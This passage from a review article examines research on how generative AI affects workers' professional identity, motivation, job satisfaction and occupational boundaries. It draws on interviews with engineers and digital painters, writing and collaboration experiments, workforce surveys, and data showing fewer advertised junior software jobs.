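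Relatedness suffered because juniors and seniors lost common ground. Juniors thought seniors were stuck in their old ways, and seniors thought juniors used AI thoughtlessly. The seniors restricted Copilot, an AI coding assistant, early on, partly to protect the company's code and partly to stop people from adding code they didn't understand. A junior who didn't use AI said a human teacher was better in the long term because small things like jokes and emotions are part of learning.

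Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the engineers preserved their skills by protecting their identity, and they question the common assumption that generative AI will erode expertise. Their evidence is weak because they didn't measure anyone's skills, and a junior who intends to think first may stop doing so when a deadline approaches. According to one of the seniors, official policy also told staff not to use ChatGPT for official work, so some of the engineers' restraint was probably compliance with that policy. *Tensions of Occupational Identity and Patterns of Identity Protection* (2025), a conference version of the study, reports the same finding about juniors and seniors. Its subtitle includes the words "Preliminary Insights", which fairly describes findings from eleven interviews.

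At SoftCloud the juniors worried more about their competence than the seniors did, whereas at the German bank the experienced consultants felt the loss. The difference probably depends on how much work each tool left to people. Newcomers at the bank could do without their older colleagues' judgement, but SoftCloud's juniors still had to write and repair code, so they had to become good at it.

### Defending, revising or leaving

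Hermann and colleagues list five ways in which people cope when AI frustrates their needs. One is *direct resolution*, or dealing with the cause. Puntoni's example is an employee who doubts their competence and takes a course in writing instructions for AI, though he adds that such skills may soon lose their value as the systems improve. The engineers who practise coding without Claude are also using direct resolution. Another way is *symbolic self-completion*, in which people display signs of their professional identity to themselves and others. For example, a consultant might emphasise the human insight that went into a presentation.

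*Dissociation* means moving away from AI. A graphic designer might return to old-fashioned techniques, or an employee might go further and try to make the system fail. *Escapism* means disengaging, as when someone lets AI do the work and spends the day scrolling on a phone. In *fluid compensation*, people turn to something else that gives them a sense of worth. They might work out what AI does badly and build their skills in those areas, much as the loan consultants turned to savings and pensions.

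Puntoni regards direct resolution and fluid compensation as more constructive than escapism and sabotage, but he judges these responses partly by what is good for the employer. A designer who goes back to ink and paper may be happier and better at her craft even if she contributes nothing to the company's AI plans.

Several of the painters revised their identity by deciding which tasks, responsibilities and claims should stay human. Meng and colleagues call this *agency partitioning*. By 2025, the hobbyist painter who had worried about her signature in 2022 always sketched by hand, let AI fill in the base colours, corrected whatever looked wrong and did the final details herself. She said this was the only way the drawing still felt like hers.

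Others didn't find such an arrangement. A design student who was one of the angriest critics in 2022 was no longer sure three years later what he could contribute. "I'm not even angry," he said. "I just don't know where I fit." A game artist believed in 2022 that his studio needed things AI couldn't provide. By 2025 he had left the company, and he knew people still in the industry who were getting offers of half his old salary.

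Hermann, Puntoni and Morewedge (2026), in *Why Gen AI Feels So Threatening to Workers*, write that these threats are producing "widespread resistance, disengagement, and even covert opposition". The painters and engineers expressed a lot of reluctance but hardly any covert opposition. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because few people would admit to sabotage in an interview, especially one their employer had arranged.

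### Whether AI complements, replaces or creates tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (Selenko, Bankins and colleagues, 2022) starts from how AI changes people's tasks, whereas self-determination theory starts from people's needs. AI can complement people's work on a task, replace them in it, or create new tasks for them. In this *functional-identity framework*, the effect on a person's identity depends on whether it can still provide what it did before the change, such as self-esteem, belonging or a sense of continuity, and on how the change affects teams and hierarchies.

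AI complements a surgeon's work when it analyses the operation video live. The operation is shorter, the patient does better and the surgeon keeps their professional identity. But complementary tools can also alter someone's standing. Psychiatrists who use AI may need to learn data management and rely on software engineers, which changes what it means to be a competent psychiatrist.

Replacement is usually harder to accept, because people can no longer do the thing that expressed their identity. But Selenko and colleagues argue that people will accept it more readily if the lost task kept them from becoming the professional they want to be. The hobbyist with the four-step routine fits this well, since she always used to get stuck on colouring. For a painter known for her colours, the same tool would take away the best part of the work. Predicting the effect of replacement therefore also requires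 knowing what the task meant to the person who did it.

New tasks can give people new roles, such as training an AI system or explaining its results to colleagues. Some people take to these roles, while others mourn their old work and avoid the new tasks. Selenko and colleagues expect people to adapt more easily if the change is gradual, they have a say in it, they can learn in a safe setting, and their coworkers accept the new version of the role.

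The framework predates ChatGPT and assumes that each AI system works in one narrow domain, so a manager could identify which function a system had. But a general assistant can complement a lawyer's research, replace her first draft and add an hour of checking in one morning. The framework is still useful for individual tasks, but managers can no longer use it to classify a whole system as complementing or replacing people's work.

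### People who feel more capable

Many of the engineers at Anthropic said that AI had brought them closer to the work they valued. They could build things outside their speciality that they would once have been scared to touch. On average, they estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it, including small tools, neglected repairs and exploratory experiments. One engineer had expected to feel scared or bored by this point but felt excited instead. They used to believe that they enjoyed writing code, but now thought that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code".

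A programmer with 25 years of experience called generative AI the end of an era, because feeling competent at coding was a core part of their satisfaction. According to Anthropic, how people react seems to depend on which aspects of engineering they find most meaningful. Engineers who want to see things built have gained a great deal, while those who love coding itself have less of it to do.

Bell and Rogers describe similar cases in law. Kronblad and Jensen (2023) studied lawyers in legal technology companies who saw themselves as visionaries making legal help cheaper and less intimidating, though the study covered digital technology in general. Rodgers and Sako (2025) studied generative AI in two large law firms. According to a summary by Fisher Phillips, one of the two firms, some lawyers learned by using the tools directly, some worked with technical experts and some avoided the technology.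 Lawyers who became skilled at instructing the AI saw this skill as an addition to their legal expertise, which they still needed to judge the results.

People can also feel threatened and encouraged at once. One painter said she was both scared and thrilled by the first AI picture that truly amazed her. *AI Identity Threats and Reinforcement in Organizations*, a theoretical paper, treats ambivalence as a separate way of relating to AI, alongside positive identification and two forms of rejection.

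Feeling more capable matters less to people who don't share in the gains. Anthropic's engineers have early access to the best tools and work in what the company calls a relatively stable field. The painters mostly had less security, and five of the 14 whom Meng and colleagues interviewed in 2025 reported shrinking pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. One illustrator used to finish one concept drawing a week, but with AI she could produce three or four a day. Her pay had hardly changed, so she earned less per drawing, and clients asked for more revisions because she was so fast.

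### What a profession can promise beginners

Most of the people who felt more capable already had a profession when generative AI arrived, whereas beginners still have to form a professional identity. The Practice's *How Lawyers Can Add Value in the Age of AI* (2026) draws on 50 interviews with chief legal officers, law firm partners and other professionals and executives. It reports that law firms and corporate legal departments now use AI for tasks they once reserved for teams of junior associates.

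Bell and Rogers think of professional identity as the reward in a bargain. Lawyers accept long training and strict discipline, and in return can expect protected expertise, interesting work and membership of a respected community. As part of the same bargain, the state lets the profession regulate itself in exchange for competent and ethical service. Bell and Rogers ask how generative AI affects this bargain as people become lawyers, do legal work and live as lawyers.

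Trainee lawyers can ask AI obvious questions without wasting a senior's time or looking foolish, which is attractive given how stressful and humiliating traditional legal training could be. But trainees who learn alone with an AI assistant have fewer chances to build relationships or see how an experienced lawyer handles a difficult client. AI can also hide a lack of knowledge. Bell and Rogers cite research in which AI helped weaker law students write better exam answers, and point out that there was no evidence the students had learned anything from it.

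Being a lawyer could become less satisfying if the work becomes routine. In a 2021 study by Yao, lawyers who worked through an online platform, with fixed prices and little contact with clients, felt more like waiters than professionals. Bell and Rogers wonder whether students will still accept years of training and regulation for an uncertain reward.

The paper leaves open whether people will avoid or leave the profession, since it has no figures on this. Its history of the profession gives some reason to doubt that they will. Lawyers had already lost some of their independence to managers and demanding corporate clients, and much of their work had become standardised, yet the profession grew enormously during the same period. People may enter law for the salary, or with only a vague idea of what lawyers do all day. If so, a profession that promises less would first disappoint junior lawyers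 and only later, if at all, run short of applicants.

### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews can reveal what a change means to the people who experience it. Usage data could show that juniors were asking Claude more questions, but not that a senior colleague missed being asked. Interviews can also uncover behaviour that nobody had thought to measure, such as the painter's rule about faces. They are poor evidence of how common a reaction is, and they can't establish whether people's skills have declined.

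Findings can depend heavily on who takes part in a study. Of the 378 visual artists surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), 80% of the creative professionals surveyed believed that AI would enhance creativity, and 66% reported higher earnings from using it. A researcher who interviewed a dozen people from only one of these groups would get a convincing account that most of the other group would reject.

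Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and they may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues. Their answers weren't anonymous, and they were talking about their employer's main product. They also had to remember how much they had used Claude a year earlier. Meng and colleagues avoided this problem by interviewing the painters every year. But the painters' tools, colleagues and pay all changed during that time, so the interviews can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of a worsening job market.

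A comparison with people who don't use AI would help, but they are becoming hard to find in some occupations. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) sets out a plan to study how developers and software testers adapt their identities. The plan uses older studies to reconstruct what those identities were before generative AI, partly because few teams may still work without it.

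Interview findings also go out of date quickly. SoftCloud's engineers described the tools of mid-2023. When Anthropic collected its data in August 2025, its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and it has since released much more capable ones. A later Anthropic report analyses about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but it covers Claude Code users in general, so it doesn't show whether the company's own engineers still keep the design work for themselves.

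## How large are the measured effects on workers?

Researchers estimate the size of AI's effects on workers by running experiments in which they randomly assign some people to use AI. They use surveys to find out how common a view or experience is. The experiments give fairly clear results for about the first half hour of AI use. The surveys cover far more people but mostly record what respondents expect to happen.

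### Half an hour of writing

*Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment that Yidan Yin of Penn State and three colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. They recruited about 270 people who worked in human resources, communications or management. Each person did two writing tasks resembling those in their own job. For the first, the researchers told some people to write unaided, some to work on their own ideas together with AI, and some to copy and paste the AI's output. Everyone wrote the second unaided. The experiment took 20 to 30 minutes.

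After each task, participants rated how much the text felt like their own (*psychological ownership*), how confident they were that they could do such a task without AI (*self-efficacy*) and how meaningful the work was. After the first task, people who had copied scored nearly 20% lower on ownership than people who had written unaided, and nearly 10% lower on self-efficacy and meaningfulness. People who had worked on their own ideas with AI scored about the same as the unaided writers.

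The fall in ownership is unsurprising, since the copiers hadn't written the text. The falls in self-efficacy and meaningfulness are more interesting because they persisted after the second task, which everyone had written alone. The researchers take this as a sign that returning to unaided work doesn't easily reverse these effects, but a second task only minutes after the first is weak evidence for that. The copiers had also written one text fewer than the others, so some of their lower confidence may reflect less practice.

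After the first task, the copiers rated their enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result up to 29% higher than the unaided writers did. After the second task, their satisfaction with the result was 21% lower than that of people who had written unaided both times. An employer who asks staff about an AI assistant just after they have used it could therefore get the most favourable answers from the people whose confidence has fallen most.

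Two other experiments found similar effects. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) tested 408 people and found that using AI for a task lowered meaning and ownership, though less so among people satisfied with their jobs. *Delegated Minds* (2026) reports an experiment in which 138 people wrote a text either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant felt less in control of the text, had put less of themselves into it, knew it less well and recognised less of themselves in it. Knowing the text less well is also a practical problem because, for example, a lawyer who has to defend a letter to a client needs to know why each sentence is there.

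Some studies found that confidence rose rather than fell. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, review an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) in which 444 professionals did realistic writing tasks. Those with access to ChatGPT reported higher job satisfaction and self-efficacy, but the effects appear to have been temporary, and the gain in satisfaction had gone after two weeks. In *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning*, Chinese design students kept a diary for 14 days of teaching. When they used AI more than usual, their confidence was only very slightly higher the next day (coefficient 0.043).

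These results are compatible if how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. Yin's collaborating group showed no losses. Her copying group was following an instruction that few employers would give explicitly, but a tight deadline could have much the same effect.

### Going back to work without AI

Wu and colleagues, also in *Scientific Reports* (2025), studied how motivation changes when people stop using AI. They ran four experiments with more than 3,500 people, who wrote Facebook posts, drafted emails, brainstormed ideas or wrote a performance review for a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for a first task and then did a second task without it. According to *Fortune* (2025), these people reported an 11% decline in intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in a task for its own sake, and a 20% increase in boredom.

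In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, the researchers say that people became bored just after doing a task well because AI had improved the quality and efficiency of the work. Writing without AI probably seemed slow by comparison.

This matters more in jobs where people often switch between working with AI and working without it. A lawyer who drafts with an AI assistant in the morning and negotiates by phone in the afternoon might feel the drop every day, while someone who always has the assistant open might rarely notice it. The engineers at Anthropic who sometimes write code without Claude to keep their skills may find this duller than it used to be. The experiments don't show whether the boredom fades once people get used to switching.

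### Judging work with an AI label

Much of the supervisory work described earlier consists of judging AI-written text. Nikolova and colleagues tested whether knowing where a text came from is enough to change how people feel about judging it. In early 2025 they asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people, from nationally representative panels, to rate the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. They told some participants that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and told the others that AI-powered marketing software had.

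People who believed that AI had written the slogans found the task 0.07 standard deviations less meaningful. This effect is small and would move someone from the median to about the 47th percentile.

The effect on effort was larger. At the end, the researchers invited everyone to suggest a slogan, and about a quarter did. Participants in the AI group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to do so, a drop of about 13%. Most of this difference came from the Dutch sample. The three researchers caution in a Brookings article that the task was short and that no participants worked directly with an AI system.

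An earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025), which Nikolova and colleagues describe, found the opposite for a different kind of effort. All 654 participants read the same short story. Those who thought ChatGPT had written it later transcribed about 19% more words than those who thought a person had. Transcription is a chore rather than a creative task like inventing a slogan, so an AI label may discourage people from offering ideas without making them lazier in general. This is only a guess, because it rests on one experiment for each kind of task.

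### How others judge people who use AI

The engineer at Anthropic who told the designers that Claude had done the work was being honest, but admitting to AI use can lower other people's opinion of the user. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, and *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each one.

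In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

The second experiment showed that their fears were justified. In it, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than the others. The penalty appeared regardless of the employee's age, gender or occupation, which the researchers varied across 384 versions of the description.

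In the third experiment, 1,718 people played hiring managers, and their pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, non-users again tended to think AI users were lazy. But when the job was to send personalised emails, a task that clearly suited AI, the penalty disappeared and AI users seemed slightly better suited to the job.

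The penalty therefore depends on the judge and the task. It has probably shrunk in offices where most people now use AI, since frequent users were less likely to call other users lazy. Reif also points out that the judges had never met the people they were judging. A partner who has worked with a lawyer for ten years has better evidence of whether she is lazy than her use of an AI assistant, but a new junior has no track record to counter that impression.

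In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same computer code. Those who believed that an engineer had written it with AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, which conflicts with what Reif and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Acar's reviewers were judging people in their own occupation and applied its prejudices, while Reif's participants read about employees in many different jobs.

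### Job satisfaction across the workforce

Surveys of whole populations mostly don't show lower job satisfaction among people who use AI more, although this might be expected if AI makes work feel less meaningful. Giuntella and colleagues (2025), cited by Nikolova and colleagues, found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI were generally no less satisfied with their jobs or their lives, although working directly with AI was associated with slightly lower well-being. In Finland, Bryson and colleagues (2026) found no relationship between how intensively people used AI and their job satisfaction, but heavier users were slightly more engaged in their work.

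The experiments and the population studies may disagree less than they seem to. Nikolova and colleagues note that American workers used generative AI for only 5.2% of their working hours in early 2026. If work felt 10% less meaningful during those hours and unchanged during the rest, the weekly average would fall by about half a percent, which would be hard to detect in a survey. This average would also hide larger effects on people who use AI for most of the day, whose professional identity is most likely to change.

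In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which seemed to provide direct evidence from a real workplace. According to Futurism, the paper purported to show that AI had greatly increased discoveries at a materials science laboratory while making the scientists less happy, and major newspapers covered it.

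In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asking for the paper to be withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, added that nobody should rely on its findings. Its figure on scientists' job satisfaction, which people still quote, therefore can't count as evidence in either direction.

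### What people fear and what has happened to them

How much people could lose depends on what they get from work besides money. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) analysed a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, and sorted the workers by their main motive. A third valued the work for its own sake, 23% for company and a sense of belonging, and 17% for recognition and prestige. Only 26% worked mainly for pay and benefits. These shares varied little by occupation or income.

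Jacobs also asked how large a guaranteed income people would need to leave their job. Most would leave for an income equal to their current salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. Among workers who valued the work for its own sake, nearly a quarter would turn down the 120% offer.

These answers are hypothetical, and Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. The answers also concern having a job at all, not having a job that AI has changed. For example, a lawyer might refuse to give up practising law at any price but not mind AI writing first drafts.

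*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey of Americans by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 64% of workers say paid work is extremely or very important to their personal identity. Among all adults, 83% expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and 62% expect most of the available jobs to be dull and unfulfilling.

Sixty-five percent of respondents agreed that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity *if* AI makes work less meaningful. They could agree with this without expecting AI to make work less meaningful. Respondents were also more hopeful about themselves than about others. Half the workers were highly confident that they could adapt their skills to their current job, and two-thirds were comfortable using AI at work or would be with more training. The engineers at SoftCloud similarly thought that AI mostly threatened other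 people.

Far fewer people report already losing a job because of AI. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon presents a summer 2026 poll of 1,250 employed Americans. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, about 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% said they had earned a promotion or advancement they linked to AI.

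Dixon's figures don't disprove the pessimists' predictions, which are about the future. Everyone in his sample had a job, so the poll left out people who had lost one and not found another. Counting lost jobs also misses people who keep their job but lose the part of it they cared about.

Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* draws on four waves of Gallup surveys of American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear that their job would be eliminated within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Employees in well-managed workplaces were an exception. Some of the gap may be because people in the most exposed occupations also use AI the most.

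The Chinese digital painters' attitudes towards AI improved while their circumstances got worse. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked them each year to rate statements from 0 to 10. The average rating for a positive attitude towards AI in creative work fell from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, then rose to 8.1 in 2024 and was 7.6 in 2025. The average rating for the worry that AI makes artworks alike fell from 7.4 in 2022 to 2.6 in 2024. By 2025, five professionals with complete records rated their worry about shrinking demand at only about 2.5.

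Yet that same year, several of the painters told interviewers they were losing pay or work. The sample is so small that the satisfied painters and the struggling ones may be different people. But a manager who saw only the scores would conclude that the painters' trouble with AI had ended around 2023.

### What the identity scales measure

None of the painters' statements were directly about professional identity. Surveys that do mention it usually measure threats to it, and often threats that people only anticipate. For example, *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption* surveyed 201 psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service, and changed statements that AI "undermines" the respondent to say that it "would undermine" them. The answers therefore measure what participants expected, and can't show whether AI has changed how they see their profession.

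In a survey of 413 records and information managers in eastern and southern Africa, those who identified strongly with AI felt less threatened by it and were readier to use it. The same was true of those who saw AI as a collaborator that could explain itself. But respondents were surveyed only once, so it is unclear whether identifying with AI made them feel less threatened or they identified with it because it had never threatened them.

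Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany. The survey used six statements about whether AI affects people's sense of distinctiveness, continuity, self-esteem and confidence. Students felt more threatened than clinicians. People who expected AI to improve medical practice felt no less threatened than people who didn't, so asking staff what they think of AI is a poor substitute for asking whether it threatens their identity.

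Questions that capture identity threat are also hard to write. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* used a six-item scale from earlier research. The researchers dropped two items because the answers to them did not rise and fall with the answers to the other four, as they should if all six measure the same thing. One of the sample items is about whether a program that predicts sepsis reduces the doctor's control over clinical decisions, and a doctor could agree that it does without feeling that their professional identity is threatened.

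*A Moderated Mediation Model of AI-Driven Identity Threats and Employee Cyberloafing* measures lost skill, lost autonomy and threats to professional identity separately. One item on lost skill reads "my specialized work-related skills are not needed anymore". With separate scores, researchers can at least test whether people who lose skills or autonomy also feel that their professional identity is threatened.

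Some scales measure professional identity directly. *AI teaching innovation behavior among college teachers* uses one with 19 statements, cut from an original 25, on topics such as knowledge of the profession, having a role model in it, and preferring it to others. A high score means a strong professional identity, but an identity can stay equally strong while its content changes completely. American librarians, for example, might have scored high both before and after internet search changed what they thought their job was, in which case a scale of this kind would not have detected the change.

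### From half an hour to a career

The experiments are good evidence about cause and effect. Yin's study randomly assigned people to copy AI text, so the copying, rather than some difference between the people, probably caused the loss of confidence. Applying these results to a whole career assumes that small effects add up when people repeat the experience every day. They might, or they might wear off, as the extra job satisfaction did in Noy and Zhang's experiment.

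A short online task also leaves out most of what makes work part of someone's identity, such as the prospect of promotion or a senior colleague saying that their writing is getting better. The effects at work could therefore be larger. They could also be smaller, because a professional with years of experience has more to base her confidence on than one writing task. Like the interviews, self-reports don't measure skill.

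Most longer studies measure something other than professional identity. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a six-month experiment with more than 7,000 workers, who were randomly selected to receive Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, or go without it. The researchers tracked what workers did in Microsoft's software, but this data can't show how they saw their profession. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* of dependence on AI covers a longer period but measures engagement and confidence at work.

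Two studies of teachers come closer to measuring changes in professional identity. *Perceived generative AI teaching intelligence and pre-service teachers' professional identity*, an experiment with trainee teachers, acknowledges that it captured short-term responses to a single task, not stable changes in identity. *Human–AI collaboration role ambiguity and university teachers’ professional identity* surveyed university teachers in mainland China at the start, after four weeks and after eight. It measured professional identity itself and took its earlier level into account, so it follows identity over time.

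But eight weeks is short compared with the six years that Pratt and colleagues followed their medical residents. The teachers were volunteers who had all already used generative AI at work or come into contact with it, so the study had no comparison group without AI. Meng and colleagues studied painters for five years, which is long enough, but they tracked identity only through interviews. None of these studies measured what people think their profession is over several years and with a comparison group.

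## How does generative AI shift who does which work?

Researchers can observe tasks moving between people more easily than they can track professional identity. An occupational boundary determines who does a task and who is responsible for the result. With generative AI, tasks have moved quite easily from engineers to product managers, from senior consultants to junior ones, and from people to software. Responsibility has moved more slowly, so some people now have to vouch for work they didn't do.

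### Technical and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble

The best evidence on boundaries between occupations comes from Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. Its new products usually start with a very small team of research and development (R&D) staff, who know what the company can make, and commercial staff, who know what it can sell. Senior executives told researchers that the two groups struggled to find time to meet and had different cultures, which could lower the quality of their ideas.

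*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run between May and July 2024, in which 791 of these professionals spent a day on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair of one R&D and one commercial employee, and with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Those given the tool also received an hour of training. Each person or pair came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Expert evaluators, who didn't know how anyone had worked, rated each proposal's quality and placed it on a seven-point scale from commercial to technical.

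Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones. With AI, both groups' proposals had much the same spread from technical to commercial. Pairs without AI tended to produce either clearly technical or clearly commercial proposals, probably because one member dominated. Pairs with AI produced a moderately more even spread.

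AI also made up for the lack of a partner. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored about 6% higher on quality, while lone workers and pairs who used AI both scored about 10% higher. Pairs therefore gained only about 40% as much from AI as lone workers did. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the other 60% of the lone workers' gain came from AI doing what a colleague would have done. The estimate is rough because the gain for pairs was small enough to be due to chance.

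Other results from the same experiment give companies a reason to keep pairing people. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with about 6% of lone workers without AI and only slightly more of those with it. People with AI were also worse at recognising their own best idea, picking it about 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI. One explanation the researchers offer is that AI tends to affirm what people suggest, while a human colleague is more likely to object.

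It is also unclear whether the balance the evaluators measured came from the participants or the AI. In many of the final proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI. Participants may have steered it through several rounds of instructions, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out, but a commercial employee could also have submitted technical ideas that she didn't fully understand. Such gaps in knowledge would cause trouble when someone had to build the product, which nobody had to do that day.

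The paper argues that AI can also replace guidance from experienced colleagues. Employees who rarely worked on new products did about as well alone with AI as pairs that included someone who regularly did such work. But the less experienced employees had little to catch up on, because even without AI, they scored almost exactly the same as experienced employees when working alone.

Four of the paper's eleven authors worked for Procter & Gamble, which had an interest in the outcome. However, the researchers publicly registered their main questions in advance, including whether AI would blur the boundary between the two functions.

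### Product managers who write code

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found people crossing occupational boundaries without being asked, unlike the Procter & Gamble participants, who did so in a one-day workshop designed for the purpose. Over eight months in 2025, Ye observed daily work at an American technology company with 200 employees and conducted more than 40 interviews. According to Tech Brew (2026), the company provided AI subscriptions and let staff decide whether and how to use them.

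Product managers, who normally decide what a product should do, started writing code, and designers took on engineering tasks. In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye says that people took on work that someone else would previously have done, or that nobody would have attempted. ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it* adds that staff found their wider responsibilities empowering, and that the company had less need to hire or bring in outside help.

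The company's software engineers, however, now had to review the code that product managers had produced with AI. The engineers no longer had exclusive control over writing code, but they were still responsible for making sure it worked. The same could happen in the invented law firm if paralegals draft contracts with the AI assistant and lawyers have to approve them. The paralegals' output would look like a productivity gain, but the firm might not measure the lawyers' extra checking.

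Ye's account also suggests how a voluntary change can become permanent. People take on extra tasks because it is exciting, and managers come to expect the higher output. In her words, "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance". A product manager who builds a small tool out of curiosity may find months later that building tools is part of the job, although nobody decided to change the role.

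Ranganathan and Ye describe their research as still in progress, and it covers one company in an industry where anyone may write code without a licence. Boundaries backed by a licence are harder to cross with AI. For example, a hospital administrator can ask an AI assistant for a diagnosis but can't lawfully treat the patient.

### What routine work teaches

People are supposed to cross the boundary between junior and senior eventually, unlike the one between designer and engineer. *Talent management in the age of generative AI*, from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes the usual route. New employees start with simple, clearly defined tasks, gradually learn enough to take on harder ones, and later pass on what they know to the next group. Much of their judgement comes from those supposedly simple early tasks.

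When junior lawyers write first drafts, they get practice and the firm can charge clients for the work, so routine drafting pays for their training. Once an AI assistant writes the drafts more cheaply, drafting no longer pays for that training. The firm then has to pay for training separately, find another way to provide it, or go without.

How much juniors learn also depends on how seniors divide the remaining work with them. In their 2026 research agenda, Faulconbridge and colleagues describe a two-year study by Anthony (2021) of how four investment banks used analytical software whose workings were hard to see. In some groups, juniors ran the analysis and seniors interpreted the results (*partitioning*), and both largely took the software for granted. In others, juniors also interpreted the results and seniors gave them feedback (*co-construction*). These groups asked more questions about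 how the software worked, gave better-considered advice and did more to develop the juniors' expertise and careers.

The software in that study wasn't generative AI, but the same choice arises with an AI assistant. In the invented firm, the senior colleague partitions the work by asking the assistant for a draft and leaving the junior to check the citations. If the junior instead had to critique the draft before the senior read it, then discuss it with her, the firm would keep most of the time it saved and the junior would still practise legal judgement. AI could also create new ways to practise. Faulconbridge and colleagues mention simulated clients with whom students could rehearse cases, including ones that go badly.

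### Junior consultants with senior tasks

In *job crafting*, employees change their own tasks and working relationships. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Reza M. Baygi and Reinout Buwalda (2025) studied how entry-level staff at a consulting firm did this with generative AI. Mayer explains in LMU's *How AI is transforming entry-level jobs* that the staff used AI to do routine tasks, work on presentations, test ideas and prepare for salary negotiations. They also asked it many of the questions they would once have taken to a manager.

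This made junior consultants more independent, but their managers now find it harder to spot gaps in their knowledge, which used to show in the questions they asked. Juniors also have fewer chances to learn from talking with their managers, and other staff don't see useful answers that stay in one person's chat history.

Managers now expect more from juniors and are less tolerant of mistakes. They expect perfect language even from people who aren't native speakers. But they can't easily tell who is good at the job, since someone who delivers a polished presentation may have contributed little to it. Juniors have responded by advertising their contribution, for example by showing a manager a useful prompt. The firm introduced interim checks, at which juniors explain how they reached their results.

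The juniors have also taken on senior work. Some manage client projects in their first or second year. According to LMU Munich School of Management's *Starting a career with AI* (2026), juniors used to spend their first two or three years mainly on preparatory work. But they aren't being promoted faster or earning more as a result, partly because a hierarchical firm has a limited number of senior posts.

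These juniors may be better or worse off, depending on what the preparatory work taught them. If it was mostly formatting slides, they have lost little and gained early experience with clients. But they may be presenting numbers to clients before they can tell whether the numbers are right if the preparatory work was how they learned to notice an implausible figure. Evidence from one consulting firm can't settle this, and fewer conversations with managers are only indirect evidence that juniors know less.

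### Fewer openings for juniors

In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) examined whether American employers advertised fewer junior software developer positions after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They used a database of nearly all online job advertisements in the United States, counting positions that required less than four years of experience as junior and those that required four or more as senior. By comparing the two groups before and after the release, they could rule out anything that affected all software hiring equally.

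Over the following 12 months, junior vacancies fell by about 15% relative to senior ones. This fall was larger than in other computer and mathematical occupations. There was no such fall in mechanical engineering, where generative AI was much less useful. Employers also asked for more experience for the same job title. The remaining junior advertisements put more emphasis on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on AI-specific skills.

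The fall in junior vacancies and the rise in required experience partly measure the same thing. If employers advertise 100 junior and 100 senior positions, then raise the requirement for eight of the junior ones from three years' experience to four, those eight now count as senior, leaving 92 junior and 108 senior vacancies. Junior vacancies have fallen by about 15% relative to senior ones, although the total hasn't changed. This affects a graduate with no experience in much the same way as cutting the eight jobs would, but it is a different decision for employers, who still need people to do the work.

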